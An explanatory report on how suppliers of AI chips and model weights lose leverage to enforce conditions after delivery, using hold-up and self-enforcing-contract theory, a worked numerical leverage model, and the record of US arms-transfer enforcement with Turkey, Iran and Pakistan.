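# How suppliers lose leverage after delivering AI chips and models under conditions

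## What is a conditional transfer of AI technology, and why does delivery matter?

A conditional transfer is a delivery of goods, software or access that comes with promises about later conduct. In the simplest case, a supplier ships AI chips to a company that runs a data centre abroad, and the company pays for them and promises never to rent them to a banned user, such as a foreign weapons laboratory. Before shipping, the supplier can withhold the chips if the company refuses to promise. But the company only has to keep its promise after the chips arrive, when the supplier can no longer withhold them. If the company rents them to the weapons laboratory a year later, the supplier needs some other way to penalize the company.

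In January 2026 the US government opened the way for conditional sales to China of the H200, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, requires that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips and that the Chinese purchaser have procedures for screening its own customers. Officials can check the test result before the chips leave the country, but screening has to continue for as long as the chips work, and a purchaser with excellent procedures at the time of sale can stop following them later.

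### Chips, weights and hosted access

AI chips are processors that perform the calculations needed to train and run AI models. Operators install them in data centre servers, often by the thousand. A chip is a physical object, so the recipient can move it, resell it or rent out its use. It also depends on firmware, the low-level software that starts the device and governs its basic functions. The manufacturer normally writes the firmware, so it is one of the few ways a supplier might keep some control over a chip it has sold.

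Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. They come as a file, and whoever holds a usable copy can run the model on their own machines without contacting the developer again. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples, which can adapt it to a specialist task but can also weaken the safeguards the developer trained in. The supplier cannot repossess the weights as it might a machine, because copying the file costs almost nothing and a recipient that returns it may have kept a duplicate.

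With hosted access, the technology stays with the supplier. The user sends a request over a network, and the supplier's computers process it and return the result. Delivery never finishes, because the supplier provides the service anew for each request and can refuse the next one. Companies sell hosted access to models and to chips alone, and a company that rents out chips can be both a recipient and a supplier. For example, a cloud company in Malaysia that buys chips from Nvidia and rents them to a Chinese developer is the recipient in the first deal and the supplier in the second.

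An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular destination or user. A retransfer is when the recipient passes the item to someone else, and many suppliers insist on a right to approve or refuse it. A US rule of January 2025 controlled the export of advanced chips, their re-export and their transfer within a foreign country, and placed separate worldwide controls on the weights of advanced models, according to JD Supra (2025), a legal briefing site. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*.

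### The hold-up problem

Economists have long studied deals in which one party commits itself irreversibly before the other has finished performing. The danger, which they call hold-up, is that the other party will use that commitment to extract better terms or ignore the agreed ones. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) is the usual reference, and it explains hold-up using the example of a printing press.

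The owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and the purchase price, spread over the machine's life, adds $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is installed, the next-highest bidder among publishers would pay only $3,500 a day to use it. Moving it elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day.

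Now suppose the original publisher says business is bad and offers a little over $3,500. The owner's best choice is to accept, because that price still covers the running costs and leaves $2,000 towards the machine, more than the owner would get by moving it elsewhere. The publisher has captured almost $2,000 a day by waiting until the press was installed. Klein and colleagues call this sum an appropriable quasi-rent, which is the amount an asset's present user pays beyond what the next-best user would. Without a second publisher, the amount the original publisher could capture would rise to $3,000, which is the agreed $5,500 minus the running costs and minus what the press would earn elsewhere.

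This can happen without an initial monopoly. *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), described how a contest among many bidders turns into a relationship between two parties who depend on each other. The cause is asset specificity, his term for when an owner cannot move an asset to another use or user without losing value. A careful contract gives only limited protection, because nobody can foresee every contingency and so every complex contract has gaps. Williamson thought that most people keep their word most of the time, but he worried about the exceptions, when something unexpected raises the stakes and one side finds it worthwhile to exploit a gap.

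How often hold-up happens is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Williamson cited more than 800 empirical tests of his wider theory by 2006 and said the results broadly supported it. But the evidence for the most famous example of hold-up has weakened. Klein and colleagues had argued that Fisher Body, which made car bodies, exploited General Motors in the 1920s, partly by refusing to put its factories near the carmaker's. Brooks, in *The holdup game*, recounts how other researchers later checked the factories' locations and found that this part of the story was false. Klein accepted the correction and proposed other versions of the story. The economist Ronald Coase thought the two companies had merely had a normal business dispute about something their contract left open, and that contracts could usually keep opportunism in check.

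Conditional transfers of AI technology can lead to disputes over whether the recipient has broken the conditions. A recipient that rents its chips to a subsidiary of a banned user may be cheating, or it may be interpreting a vague clause in its own favour, and the supplier has to decide which before retaliating.

### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, a scholar of multinational companies, described a similar reversal between companies and governments in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. A mining company can choose among several countries, so a government that wants a mine has to offer attractive terms. Once the company has invested in a mine, it cannot move it, and the government can raise taxes, add conditions or, at the extreme, seize the property. Meanwhile, local firms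 learn the trade, and the company's profits flow visibly abroad. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) quotes Vernon's version of what the host government then asks: "What have you done for me lately?"

In *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal derive Vernon's pattern from the hold-up problem. A sovereign host state takes the publisher's place and, unlike the publisher, can rewrite the rules that bind it. They propose an investment treaty that restricts the host state's freedom to change the terms.

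Vernon's model fits the wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s, though outcomes varied. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had cultivated allies inside and outside the country, obtained nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing. The model fits much less well outside natural resources. Eden and colleagues report that manufacturers, especially in high technology, mostly kept their bargaining power because the host country still wanted the next product or process. In Mexico, the government was strongest when foreign carmakers were trying to enter the country, and it lost bargaining power once their factories were part of the local economy.

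A chip supplier resembles both kinds of company. Like the mine, the chips it has already delivered no longer give it leverage, but the better chips it will sell next year still do, like the manufacturer's stream of new technology.

### What differs in an AI transfer

In the textbook cases, the party at risk is an investor who still owns the asset, expects to earn from it for years, and stands to lose money. In a conditional transfer, the supplier performs first by handing over the asset. Once the recipient has paid in full, it has no quasi-rent left to capture. Only its promise about conduct is outstanding, so the supplier stands to lose compliance more than payment.

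When a publisher underpays a press owner, the owner notices the same day, but a data centre may serve a banned user without leaving any trace the supplier can see. The supplier then has to discover the breach before it can respond. A price dispute can also be settled by splitting the difference or paying arrears, whereas a model that the banned user has already trained stays trained.

Enforcement is also more complicated when a government sets the condition and a company makes the sale. The government wants the buyer to keep its promise, but the company earns the revenue and may lose a good customer by enforcing the terms. The theory of hold-up usually assumes that the party harmed by a broken promise is also the one bargaining with the buyer. With AI chips, the government and the company may differ considerably in how willing they are to confront the buyer.

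### Three sources of leverage

Leverage is the loss that a supplier can credibly impose on a recipient that breaks its promises. For a recipient that weighs costs and benefits, the promise holds only while that expected loss exceeds the gain from breaking it. After delivery the loss can come from three places:

- **Withholding what is still to come.** The supplier refuses the next shipment, spare parts, software updates or a newer model.
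- **Disabling what it has delivered.** The supplier switches off the chips, or revokes a key without which they will not run.
- **Punishing by other means.** The supplier sues, keeps a deposit or, if it is a state, imposes sanctions or withdraws favours that have nothing to do with AI.

All three appear in the analysis of the printing press. Klein and colleagues thought that companies rely heavily on the threat to withdraw future business, since lawsuits are slow and expensive. They discussed courts and bonds as alternatives. They also noted that the press owner can threaten to remove the press mid-contract. The threat is credible even though it is illegal, because even a short stoppage badly hurts a newspaper.

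An episode in 2026 shows that withholding new chips can leave those already delivered in use. On 31 May the Commerce Department announced that it would enforce licence requirements on advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, even for their sites in other countries. It had left that route open for about a year, and Quartz (2026) relayed a supply-chain source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the department did not tell data centres to stop using those chips, or tell anyone to stop servicing them. This was a gap in enforcement and not a broken promise, but after a breach, too, new shipments would stop and the installed machines would keep running.

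Leverage also differs from control, which is the power to decide what the recipient is able to do. A company that hosts its own model has control because it can close a banned user's account without threatening anyone. A company that has shipped chips may be unable to block anybody from using them, but it can still penalize a breach by withholding future shipments from a recipient that wants more. Leverage therefore depends on the recipient's plans and alternatives. It fails if the recipient has all the chips it needs, has found another seller, or wants the forbidden use badly enough to accept the penalty. Control fails for more technical reasons, such as the recipient finding a way around a lock. A supplier can use an off-switch for control, by stopping the forbidden use, or for leverage, by holding the switch in reserve as a penalty.

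### Hold-up in the other direction

Recipients make irreversible commitments too. In the printing example, the owner of the press could invent a breakdown and demand more than $5,500, because the newspaper has to appear tomorrow. An operator that has designed its building, power supply and software around one company's chips is in a position comparable to the newspaper's. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, wrote that the Gulf states have placed a huge bet on Nvidia, so turmoil inside a single American company now threatens their plans.

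Data-centre operators in Southeast Asia came under more direct pressure in November 2026, when the US government began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to the four Asian countries (*Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*, Free Press Journal, 2026). The restrictions also cover Chinese customers' remote use of chips already abroad. Existing providers have until February to obtain a US licence to keep selling this access (*Nvidia asks partners to hold server shipments to Southeast Asia*, EconoTimes, 2026). A cloud company that has kept all its commitments may still be left with a half-filled data centre.

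Suppliers are worse off when buyers fear such treatment. Klein and colleagues predicted that a publisher afraid of hold-up would pay for standby presses it did not otherwise need and would avoid investments that locked it in. A chip buyer's equivalent of a standby press is a second supplier, and every chip that supplier can provide reduces the harm the buyer suffers if the first one refuses to sell.

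The Gulf deals of 2025 gave each side leverage over the other. Just Security cited reports that the United Arab Emirates could buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to US companies operating data centres there. Those US companies are in much the same position as Vernon's mining company, with expensive property on another state's territory. If relations worsened, Washington could limit export licences, while the Gulf states could freeze payments, turn to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argues that the Saudis and Emiratis will also gain long-term leverage if American AI companies come to rely on Gulf energy to train their models.

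Washington has since made its threat to withhold chips harder to use. In July 2026 it let the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, obtain advanced chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The Commerce Department cited the country's help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. Before July, US officials could withhold chips from G42 just by not approving an application. Now they would have to take licence-free access away from a partner whose help and money they want for other reasons.

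## How fast does a supplier's leverage shrink?

A supplier's leverage shrinks as it delivers, as the recipient finds substitutes, and as the delivered goods lose value. A small model shows how these effects combine. It is only an illustration, with round numbers that do not describe any actual deal:

**L = p × q × (W + r × S)**

L is the supplier's leverage, p is the chance that the supplier detects a breach, and q is the chance that it then acts. W is the value of everything the supplier can still withhold, minus whatever the recipient could replace from elsewhere. S is the remaining value of what the supplier has already delivered, and r is the share of that value the supplier can disable. B is the recipient's gain from breaking the promise. Complying is in the recipient's interest as long as L is at least B.

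The model leaves out lawsuits, sanctions and deposits, which would add another term.

The chance that a breach is punished is p times q, which can be low even when p and q are both moderate. A supplier that detects half of all breaches and acts on half of those punishes one breach in four. To be deterred, the recipient must then stand to lose at least four times what it would gain from a breach.

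### A worked example

Suppose a supplier agrees to deliver chips in five yearly tranches. Each tranche is worth 20 a year to the recipient for five years, or 100 in total, and nothing after that. The recipient has paid for everything in advance and gets no refund if deliveries stop. Both p and q are 0.5, the gain from breach is 60, and the recipient values a tranche due in four years as much as one due tomorrow.

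After the first tranche, four are still to come, so W is 400 and leverage is a quarter of that, or 100. At that level, the recipient complies. Each further tranche reduces leverage by 25, so after the third it is 50. The recipient now does better by breaking its promise, even though doing so puts the last two tranches at risk.

If the supplier can disable half the value of what it has delivered, the promise lasts longer. Just after the third tranche, the newest chips are worth 100, last year's 80 and the first year's 60, so S is 240. Half of that plus the 200 still to come is 320, which gives leverage of 80. After the fourth tranche leverage is 60, equal to the gain from breach, and after the fifth it is less than that gain.

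| Tranches delivered | W | S | Leverage, nothing disabled | Leverage, half disabled | Leverage, nothing disabled, rival replaces half of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 112.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 300 | 180 | 75 | 97.5 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 200 | 240 | 50 | 80 | 25 |
| 4 | 100 | 280 | 25 | 60 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 37.5 | 0 |

If a rival can replace half of what the supplier withholds and the supplier cannot disable anything, compliance fails after the first tranche (last column).

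Delivering everything at once is even worse for the supplier. If it can't disable the chips, it has no leverage from the first day. If it can disable half their value, its leverage starts at 62.5, just above the 60 it needs, and falls to 50 after a year. If the chips lose value at a steady rate, the supplier's leverage drops below 60 after about ten weeks.

If better detection raised p to 0.9, leverage with nothing disabled would be 90 after the third tranche and 45 after the fourth, so compliance would last one tranche longer. Leverage would still be zero after the fifth.

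The supplier has less leverage if the recipient pays on delivery, because the recipient then saves the price of any tranche the supplier cancels. If a tranche of chips is worth 100 and costs 70, the recipient loses only 30 when the supplier cancels it. Leverage after the first tranche is then 30 instead of 100, and the recipient breaks its promise immediately.

### The last-tranche problem

The table is based on the assumption that a recipient that meets the conditions will receive all five tranches, but a supplier that thinks ahead may not deliver them. Game theorists analyse such situations using backward induction, which means working out what each side would do at the end of the deal and then reasoning back to the start.

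Suppose a supplier cannot disable anything it has delivered and would rather not ship a tranche if it expects a breach to follow. Once the fifth and last tranche has arrived, the recipient has nothing to lose and will break its promise. The supplier foresees this and does not ship the fifth. A recipient holding four tranches then knows that the fifth will not come however well it behaves, so it breaks its promise after the fourth. The same reasoning rules out shipping the fourth tranche and each one before it. No deal takes place, although both sides would have preferred five deliveries and a kept promise.

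*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) makes the same point about companies that invest abroad. If there is a final period, the host government will certainly seize the investment then, and a company that knows this will not invest.

A supplier that badly wants the revenue may ship the fifth tranche even though it knows the promise will then lapse. In that case, the earlier threats remain credible and the figures in the table still hold. The unravelling is worst for suppliers that care most about the condition.

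People also tend to cooperate for longer than backward induction predicts. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take money and end the game or let the pot grow. In theory, the first player should take the money immediately, but *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2004) cites experiments in which the players carried on for several rounds. The paper adds that a little generosity can prevent cooperation from unravelling, for example if a builder is willing to hammer in the last nail for free. A supplier would be unwise to count on either effect when a government badly wants the forbidden use.

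A supplier can escape this problem more dependably if no tranche is known to be the last. Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris explain in *Time Flies* that cooperation can survive when the players do not know which period is the last. Another period may always follow, so they cannot reason backward from a known end.

Suppose in the model that the supplier ships a tranche worth 100 every year and there is always an 80% chance that the relationship lasts another year. The expected value of future tranches is 80 + 64 + 51 + ... = 400, so leverage stays at 100 after every tranche. Compliance requires the yearly chance of continuing to be at least 71%. At 60%, future tranches are worth only 150 and leverage is 37.5, so an open-ended contract gives the supplier little leverage if both sides expect it to lapse soon.

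Impatience reduces leverage much as doubt does. A recipient in the original five-tranche deal might value next year's tranche at 80, the following year's at 64, and so on. After the first delivery, the four outstanding tranches would be worth 236 to the recipient, and the supplier's leverage would be 59, just below the gain from breach.

A supplier and recipient can sometimes keep a deal even when it has a fixed end. Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, under weak conditions, a long enough finite game can support almost any outcome that an endless one can. The proof requires the final rounds to have more than one stable outcome, so that the players can reward good behaviour with the better one. For a supplier and recipient, the better outcome might be cooperation after the last delivery, and the worse one mutual avoidance. This method fails if the recipient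 will break its promise at the end regardless of what happened before.

### What the theory of self-enforcing agreements adds

The comparison between L and B comes from Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), which analysed deals that no outside party enforces. Each side stops cooperating if and only if its immediate gain from stopping is larger than the present value of what it expects from continuing. In a 1987 book chapter with the same title, Telser explained that the injured party's only remedy for a violation is to end the agreement once it discovers the breach. No third party decides whether a violation took place, whether it was wilful, or how much damage it did.

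A supplier can withhold future shipments without having to prove a violation in court. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, distinguishes what the parties themselves can observe from what they can verify to an outside enforcer such as a court. A chip supplier may be fairly sure that its customer is serving a banned user but unable to prove it. It would lose a lawsuit, but it can still refuse the next shipment. The supplier can also be wrong, or pretend to be suspicious to demand better terms, and the recipient has nobody to appeal to.

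Watson notes that almost all contracts combine the two kinds of enforcement. For a conditional transfer, a court might enforce payment, while the threat of losing future deliveries enforces the recipient's promise about conduct.

### Should deliveries grow or shrink?

If the prospect of future deliveries makes a recipient comply with the conditions, the supplier can choose the size and timing of those deliveries to strengthen the threat of withholding them. The two main models of gradual investment differ on whether the instalments should get larger or smaller.

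Thomas and Worrall modelled a company that decides every year how much to invest in a country whose government can seize that year's whole output. No court can stop the government, so the penalty is that the company never invests there again. The government keeps its word only if its agreed share that year, plus the present value of its future shares, at least equals the output it could seize. In one of their examples, good and bad years are equally likely, and efficient investment yields 4 in a good year and nothing in a bad one. Even if the company gives up all its expected profit, that investment is sustainable only if the government values next year's income at least two-thirds as much as this year's.

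Under the best arrangement for the company, it invests little at first and the government's rewards come late. As those rewards draw nearer, the government has more to lose, so the company can safely invest more. Investment never falls, and it rises until it reaches either the efficient level or the highest level the threat can support. If the government is indifferent to risk, it receives nothing until investment has almost peaked. Meanwhile, the company's expected future returns decline. The version published in 1994 presents this decline as an extension of Vernon's obsolescing bargain.

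*The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray 2002) shows that this pattern is very general. When one side can commit to the current agreement, the other can renege, and the temptation to renege limits what they can agree on, every efficient deal eventually settles on the terms that are best for the side that can renege. In one of Ray's examples, a lender makes growing loans and at first takes the borrower's entire output as repayment. Later the loan size levels off and the borrower keeps all the surplus. A chip supplier that followed this pattern would start with small shipments on terms that were poor for the recipients, then offer larger shipments on better terms to those that kept their promises.

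Companies have staged investments for similar reasons. Thomas and Worrall describe an oil project at Cold Lake in Canada, which Imperial Oil cancelled in 1981 after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme. The project later resumed in six stages. An executive said the company wanted "to make sure the incentives are still there."

In Pitchford and Snyder's model, by contrast, the instalments have to shrink. A seller makes an investment that benefits a buyer, who can keep the benefit without paying. If the seller invests everything first, the buyer pays nothing, so a seller who expects this will not invest. If the seller invests in instalments, the buyer pays for each one to get the next. This works only if no instalment is worth more to the buyer than the future investment the buyer would lose by refusing to pay. As total investment nears the most that is worth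 making, the buyer has less left to lose, so each instalment must be smaller than the one before.

In their numerical example, the ideal total investment is 1, and after each instalment there is a 10% chance that the relationship breaks down for unrelated reasons. Their formula gives first five instalments of about 0.20, 0.11, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04. The total approaches 0.81 if the relationship survives. On average, the two sides obtain 90% of the possible gains, compared with none if the investment were not split into instalments.

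The models' results differ because they are based on different assumptions about how much the recipient will eventually want. Pitchford and Snyder's total has a ceiling, as it would for a customer that wants to fill one data centre and then stop. In Thomas and Worrall's basic version, each investment wears out within a year, so the government always needs more. When they allow equipment to last longer, the stock grows to a maximum, after which the company only replaces what wears out. A chip supplier's leverage after a data centre is full therefore depends on how long the chips last. The operator needs to replace a fifth of them each year if they last five years, but only a tenth if they last ten.

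The ability to disable chips also makes larger instalments safer. Pitchford and Snyder contrast their result with an earlier model of venture capital, in which later instalments eventually grow because the investor builds up collateral. Chips that the supplier can switch off are a little like collateral. In the worked example, the value of the delivered chips rises from 100 to 300 over the five years, and the supplier could take away half of that. The ability to disable chips helps only if the switch works and the recipient believes the supplier would use it.

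Gradual delivery has practical limits. Pitchford and Snyder assume that the buyer can observe each instalment for free, and they warn that any fixed cost of checking or restarting would make cooperation unravel, because the last instalments would be too small to justify that cost. Inspecting a data centre is expensive. The goods may also be hard to divide into instalments. A customer cannot do much with a fifth of a weights file, so the first usable delivery of a model is the whole model. The supplier can still release better models one at a time, but each is a single large instalment.

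Other work on hold-up is more optimistic about investment, though it deals less with promises about later conduct. *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup* (Che and Sákovics, 2004) lets both parties keep investing until they agree on terms, and finds that hold-up need not cause underinvestment if they are patient enough. *Hold-Up and Durable Trading Opportunities* (Watson and Wignall, 2010) finds that whether the parties can trade only once or at any later time makes no difference by itself, and that who completes the trade matters much more. If the buyer completes it by installing the goods, a simple contract requiring payment on installation can give the seller enough reason to invest. If the seller completes it by delivering, this may be impossible. The contract relies on a court that can verify whether the trade took place. It would be much harder to write one that requires payment whenever a recipient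 quietly rents chips to a prohibited customer.

### Weak points of the model

The gain from breach is unlikely to stay at 60. A recipient can do more with five tranches of chips than with one, including training larger models for a banned user. Suppose the gain is 20 for each tranche delivered. With nothing disabled, compliance still fails after the third tranche. With half disabled, it now fails after the fourth, when leverage is 60 and the gain is 80. The gain could also fall as the chips become outdated, or jump if a war breaks out.

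Gradual delivery has a serious problem when chips are supplied under conditions. The recipient has to keep its promise for all the chips it has ever received, while the supplier has less and less left to deliver. In Pitchford and Snyder's model, by contrast, the buyer settles its debt for each instalment by paying.

Delay weakens the threat further, because W includes only what remains undelivered when the supplier acts, which may be long after the breach. If a recipient breaks its promise after the first tranche and the supplier responds only after the third, leverage at the time of the breach is 50, not 100, so the recipient would have no reason to comply even at the start.

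The chance that the supplier acts, q, depends partly on political choices. It may be lowest when W is largest, because a supplier that cancels four tranches also loses the business they would have brought. Thomas and Worrall report that the US government could punish countries that seized American property but was reluctant to do so for fear of damaging relations. After Brazil nationalised a telephone company in 1962, Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to governments that seized American investments and did not meet their obligations within six months.

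The United States invoked the law only once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of American oil companies. After losing its aid, Sri Lanka nationalised almost all the remaining facilities. In the model's terms, Washington had used up W in a single penalty and had nothing left to deter the next seizure. Congress gradually weakened the law and had in effect dropped it by 1973. A supplier might do better to withhold one tranche at a time, although a smaller penalty also deters less.

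A permanent cut-off is also difficult to sustain because both sides may gain by resuming trade once the breach is in the past. A recipient that expects this has less to fear. In a simple case that Thomas and Worrall examined, without renegotiation, efficient investment was possible if the government valued next year's income at 50% or more of this year's. With renegotiation, the threshold rose to about 71%. In the worked example, a recipient that expects to lose one tranche and then be forgiven stands to lose 100 after the first delivery instead of 400, so leverage is only 25.

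The model also leaves out reputation, which could raise leverage considerably. A recipient caught cheating might lose access to other suppliers, and a supplier that punishes one recipient may deter others. If a breach would also lose the recipient 40 in business elsewhere, leverage after the third tranche would rise from 50 to 60, just enough for compliance. After the fifth, the extra loss would have to be 240. Imposing such losses would require suppliers to share information and act together. Thomas and Worrall observe that international lenders do this to some extent through cross-default clauses, which allow one lender to act when a borrower defaults on another. They thought foreign investors generally could not expect such support from other companies or their home governments.

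The historical record does not settle how much these omissions matter. According to one count cited by Thomas and Worrall, governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign-owned firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. By value, these were only 4.4% of the foreign-owned firms in those countries, so the governments left most foreign investment alone even though no court could have stopped them. But in another count, covering 1956 to 1972 and dominated by Cuba, governments seized nearly 20% of foreign assets without compensation. Fidel Castro's government, like others that came to power in revolutions, wanted the property for political reasons, and the prospect of losing future investment did little to deter it.

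## What have arms suppliers managed to enforce after delivery?

Governments have sold weapons under conditions for decades, and the United States, the world's largest arms exporter, has a long public record of what happened afterwards. The record shows roughly how often a supplier notices a breach and acts on it, and how much it can harm the buyer by withholding what it still supplies.

### The American rules

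Under US law, a government that receives American arms may use them only for agreed purposes, may not pass them to anyone else without US consent, and must keep them secure. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, calls breaches of these duties purpose, transfer and security violations. If an agreement does not name the permitted purposes, the Arms Export Control Act limits them to a short list that includes internal security and legitimate self-defence.

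The main penalty is the loss of future deliveries. A country that commits a substantial violation becomes ineligible for further arms until the president decides the violation has stopped and will not recur. The president can continue cash sales by certifying that a cut-off would seriously harm US security, unless Congress overrules the decision. In the model, this penalty consists entirely of W, the value of what the supplier can still withhold.

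The law has stricter reporting requirements for unauthorised transfers than for misuse or security violations. The State Department must tell Congress immediately about any unauthorised transfer that has taken place, however small, but it has to report a violation of the rules on how arms may be used or secured only if the violation may be substantial.

The Act also requires the government to monitor all the arms it sells, leases or exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles*. The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers sales between governments. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers commercial exports, with checks before licensing and before and after shipment. Embassy staff carry out these checks, and in 2016 nine State Department employees and three contractors administered them from Washington. That year the department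 authorised 38,398 export licence applications, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that wants the United States to sell far fewer weapons.

### What inspectors can see

Golden Sentry has two levels. For routine monitoring, officials at each embassy must look at one or more American-supplied items every quarter, usually while visiting a base for some other reason. For sensitive weapons, they visit once a year to count the items by serial number and inspect the storage site. GAO describes an official who found night-vision devices missing during such a count. Another noticed markings on some vehicles that suggested the recipient had given them to an unauthorised unit.

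Inspectors can therefore find out where a weapon is, but they learn much less about how the recipient uses it. For example, they cannot tell what an aircraft bombed last week by inspecting it in its hangar. In 2022 GAO found that the Defense Department had not designed its checks to detect whether recipients used weapons for unauthorized purposes, and two years later the department was still arranging a study of the problem.

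War makes it difficult even to count delivered weapons. American officials could not reach some storage sites in Ukraine, and since 2022 the United States has let recipients in dangerous areas count their own stocks and report the results. More staff helped. The Intercept (2025) reports that early reviews criticised the tracking of sensitive weapons in Ukraine, but later ones found marked improvement.

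By February 2025 the Defense Department had a list of 158 possible violations. At least 12 had come to light through the news or social media, and recipients had reported 15 themselves. The list probably omits some of what inspectors saw. One defence official told GAO that colleagues might not report badly secured night-vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the recipient.

Follow-up was worse than detection. The State Department had told Congress about three violations since 2019 and could not show that it had assessed most of the others. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 were more than three years old. One official did not remember a report that an American military vehicle had reached a terrorist organisation. GAO examined 12 incidents closely and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while the investigations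 were under way.

These figures include incidents as minor as the wrong lock on a storeroom door, so they do not show that the US government ignores 98% of serious breaches. The State Department does sometimes act. After one unauthorised transfer, it paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars. But the audit suggests that q, the chance that the supplier acts, is at least as weak a point as detection.

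Vague terms also make conditions harder to enforce. In one case, the Defense Department suspected that a recipient was using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department decided that this was not a violation because the sales agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use.

The Trump administration is now revising the system. A February 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), calls for clearer criteria for which weapons need the stricter checks and a plan to reduce the "onerous" process of approving retransfers. It also sets up a group to coordinate monitoring between departments. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, sees these instructions as mostly deregulation.

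### Cutting off spare parts

Modern weapons wear out quickly without parts and maintenance, so a supplier keeps some leverage after delivery. How much depends on the recipient's alternatives. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) lists the main ones, including the recipient's own arms industry and its ability to convert to another supplier's equipment. It also notes that a country facing an imminent threat loses more from a gap in supply, and that a recipient that changes suppliers may lose access to parts for its existing weapons.

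Under a 1947 agreement, Turkey needed American consent to use US military aid for any purpose other than the one it was given for. In June 1964, when Turkey was considering intervening in Cyprus, President Lyndon Johnson wrote to its prime minister that the United States could not agree to the use of American-supplied equipment there.

Turkey held back, but it is hard to say how much the condition contributed, because Johnson also warned that NATO might not defend Turkey if the Soviet Union responded. The letter did lasting damage to US relations with Turkey. Bianet's *Pentagon's Ultimatum Evokes Memories of 'Johnson Letter' in Turkey* quotes a CIA cable reporting that Turks generally believed their country now had to become more independent of the United States.

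Ten years later Turkey did invade, using American weapons. Congress responded with an arms embargo that took effect in February 1975, in protest at what it saw as the Ford administration's tilt towards Turkey, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. American intelligence agencies expected the loss of spare parts to hurt at once. A three-week cut-off the previous December had already forced Turkey to reschedule maintenance and strip some equipment for parts. Their *Interagency Intelligence Memorandum* predicted that the Turkish air force would be seriously affected in about three months if it could not find parts elsewhere.

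Turkey had to ask Libya for tyres for its F-104 fighters, according to Yetkin (2018) in *Turkey's test on technology*. It retaliated by taking control of 21 American installations, which housed about 5,000 personnel. The United States was now harming an ally whose bases it needed and whose army was the second largest in NATO.

By October 1975 Congress was already moving to relax the embargo. *House lifts arms ban on Turkey* (The Press, 1975) reported that a bill would let Turkey buy $185 million of military equipment, including 24 fighters it had ordered before the ban. Turkey could also buy other arms commercially as long as it did not violate the ceasefire in Cyprus. This condition was much easier to meet because Turkish troops could stay where they were. They were still in Cyprus when Congress ended the embargo in 1978.

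A paper in the Ford Library argues that the embargo had blocked progress towards a settlement. The Ford administration had opposed the embargo from the start, so it had reason to stress the failure, but the outcome supports the administration's view. The embargo also weakened future American leverage. *The U.S. Arms Embargo of 1975–1978 and Its Effects*, a thesis on the Turkish defence industry, concludes that it caused problems at the time but eventually helped Turkey build a strong arms industry of its own.

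Iran had to manage without its supplier for much longer. The Shah's government had ordered 80 F-14 fighters, and 79 had arrived by the time the 1979 revolution ended American support. The F-14 needed more maintenance than most weapons of its time, yet Iran flew it throughout the war with Iraq in the 1980s and still had some in service more than forty years after the revolution. Iranian technicians kept the aircraft flying with parts they stripped from other F-14s, made themselves or got from smugglers.

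The cut-off did reduce the number of F-14s Iran could fly at any one time, but the United States had to keep working to preserve even this effect. After the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon began shredding them to keep their parts from reaching Iran, and in 2008 Congress banned the sale of surplus parts.

A supplier may not know how much harm a cut-off would do. Hill (2025) reported from a later GAO audit that the Defense Department does not systematically collect information on how well the surplus equipment it has given to other countries still works. Without such information, a supplier would find it hard to predict whether a recipient could hold out for three months or for years.

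### Withholding undelivered aircraft

A supplier can still withhold goods it has not delivered, as the United States did with Pakistan. Under the Pressler Amendment, a 1985 US law, Pakistan could receive military aid only if the president certified every year that the country had no nuclear explosive device. In October 1990, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify this. Pakistan kept the F-16 fighters it already had, about 40 of them, but the United States withheld another 28 built for Pakistan and stored them in the Arizona desert.

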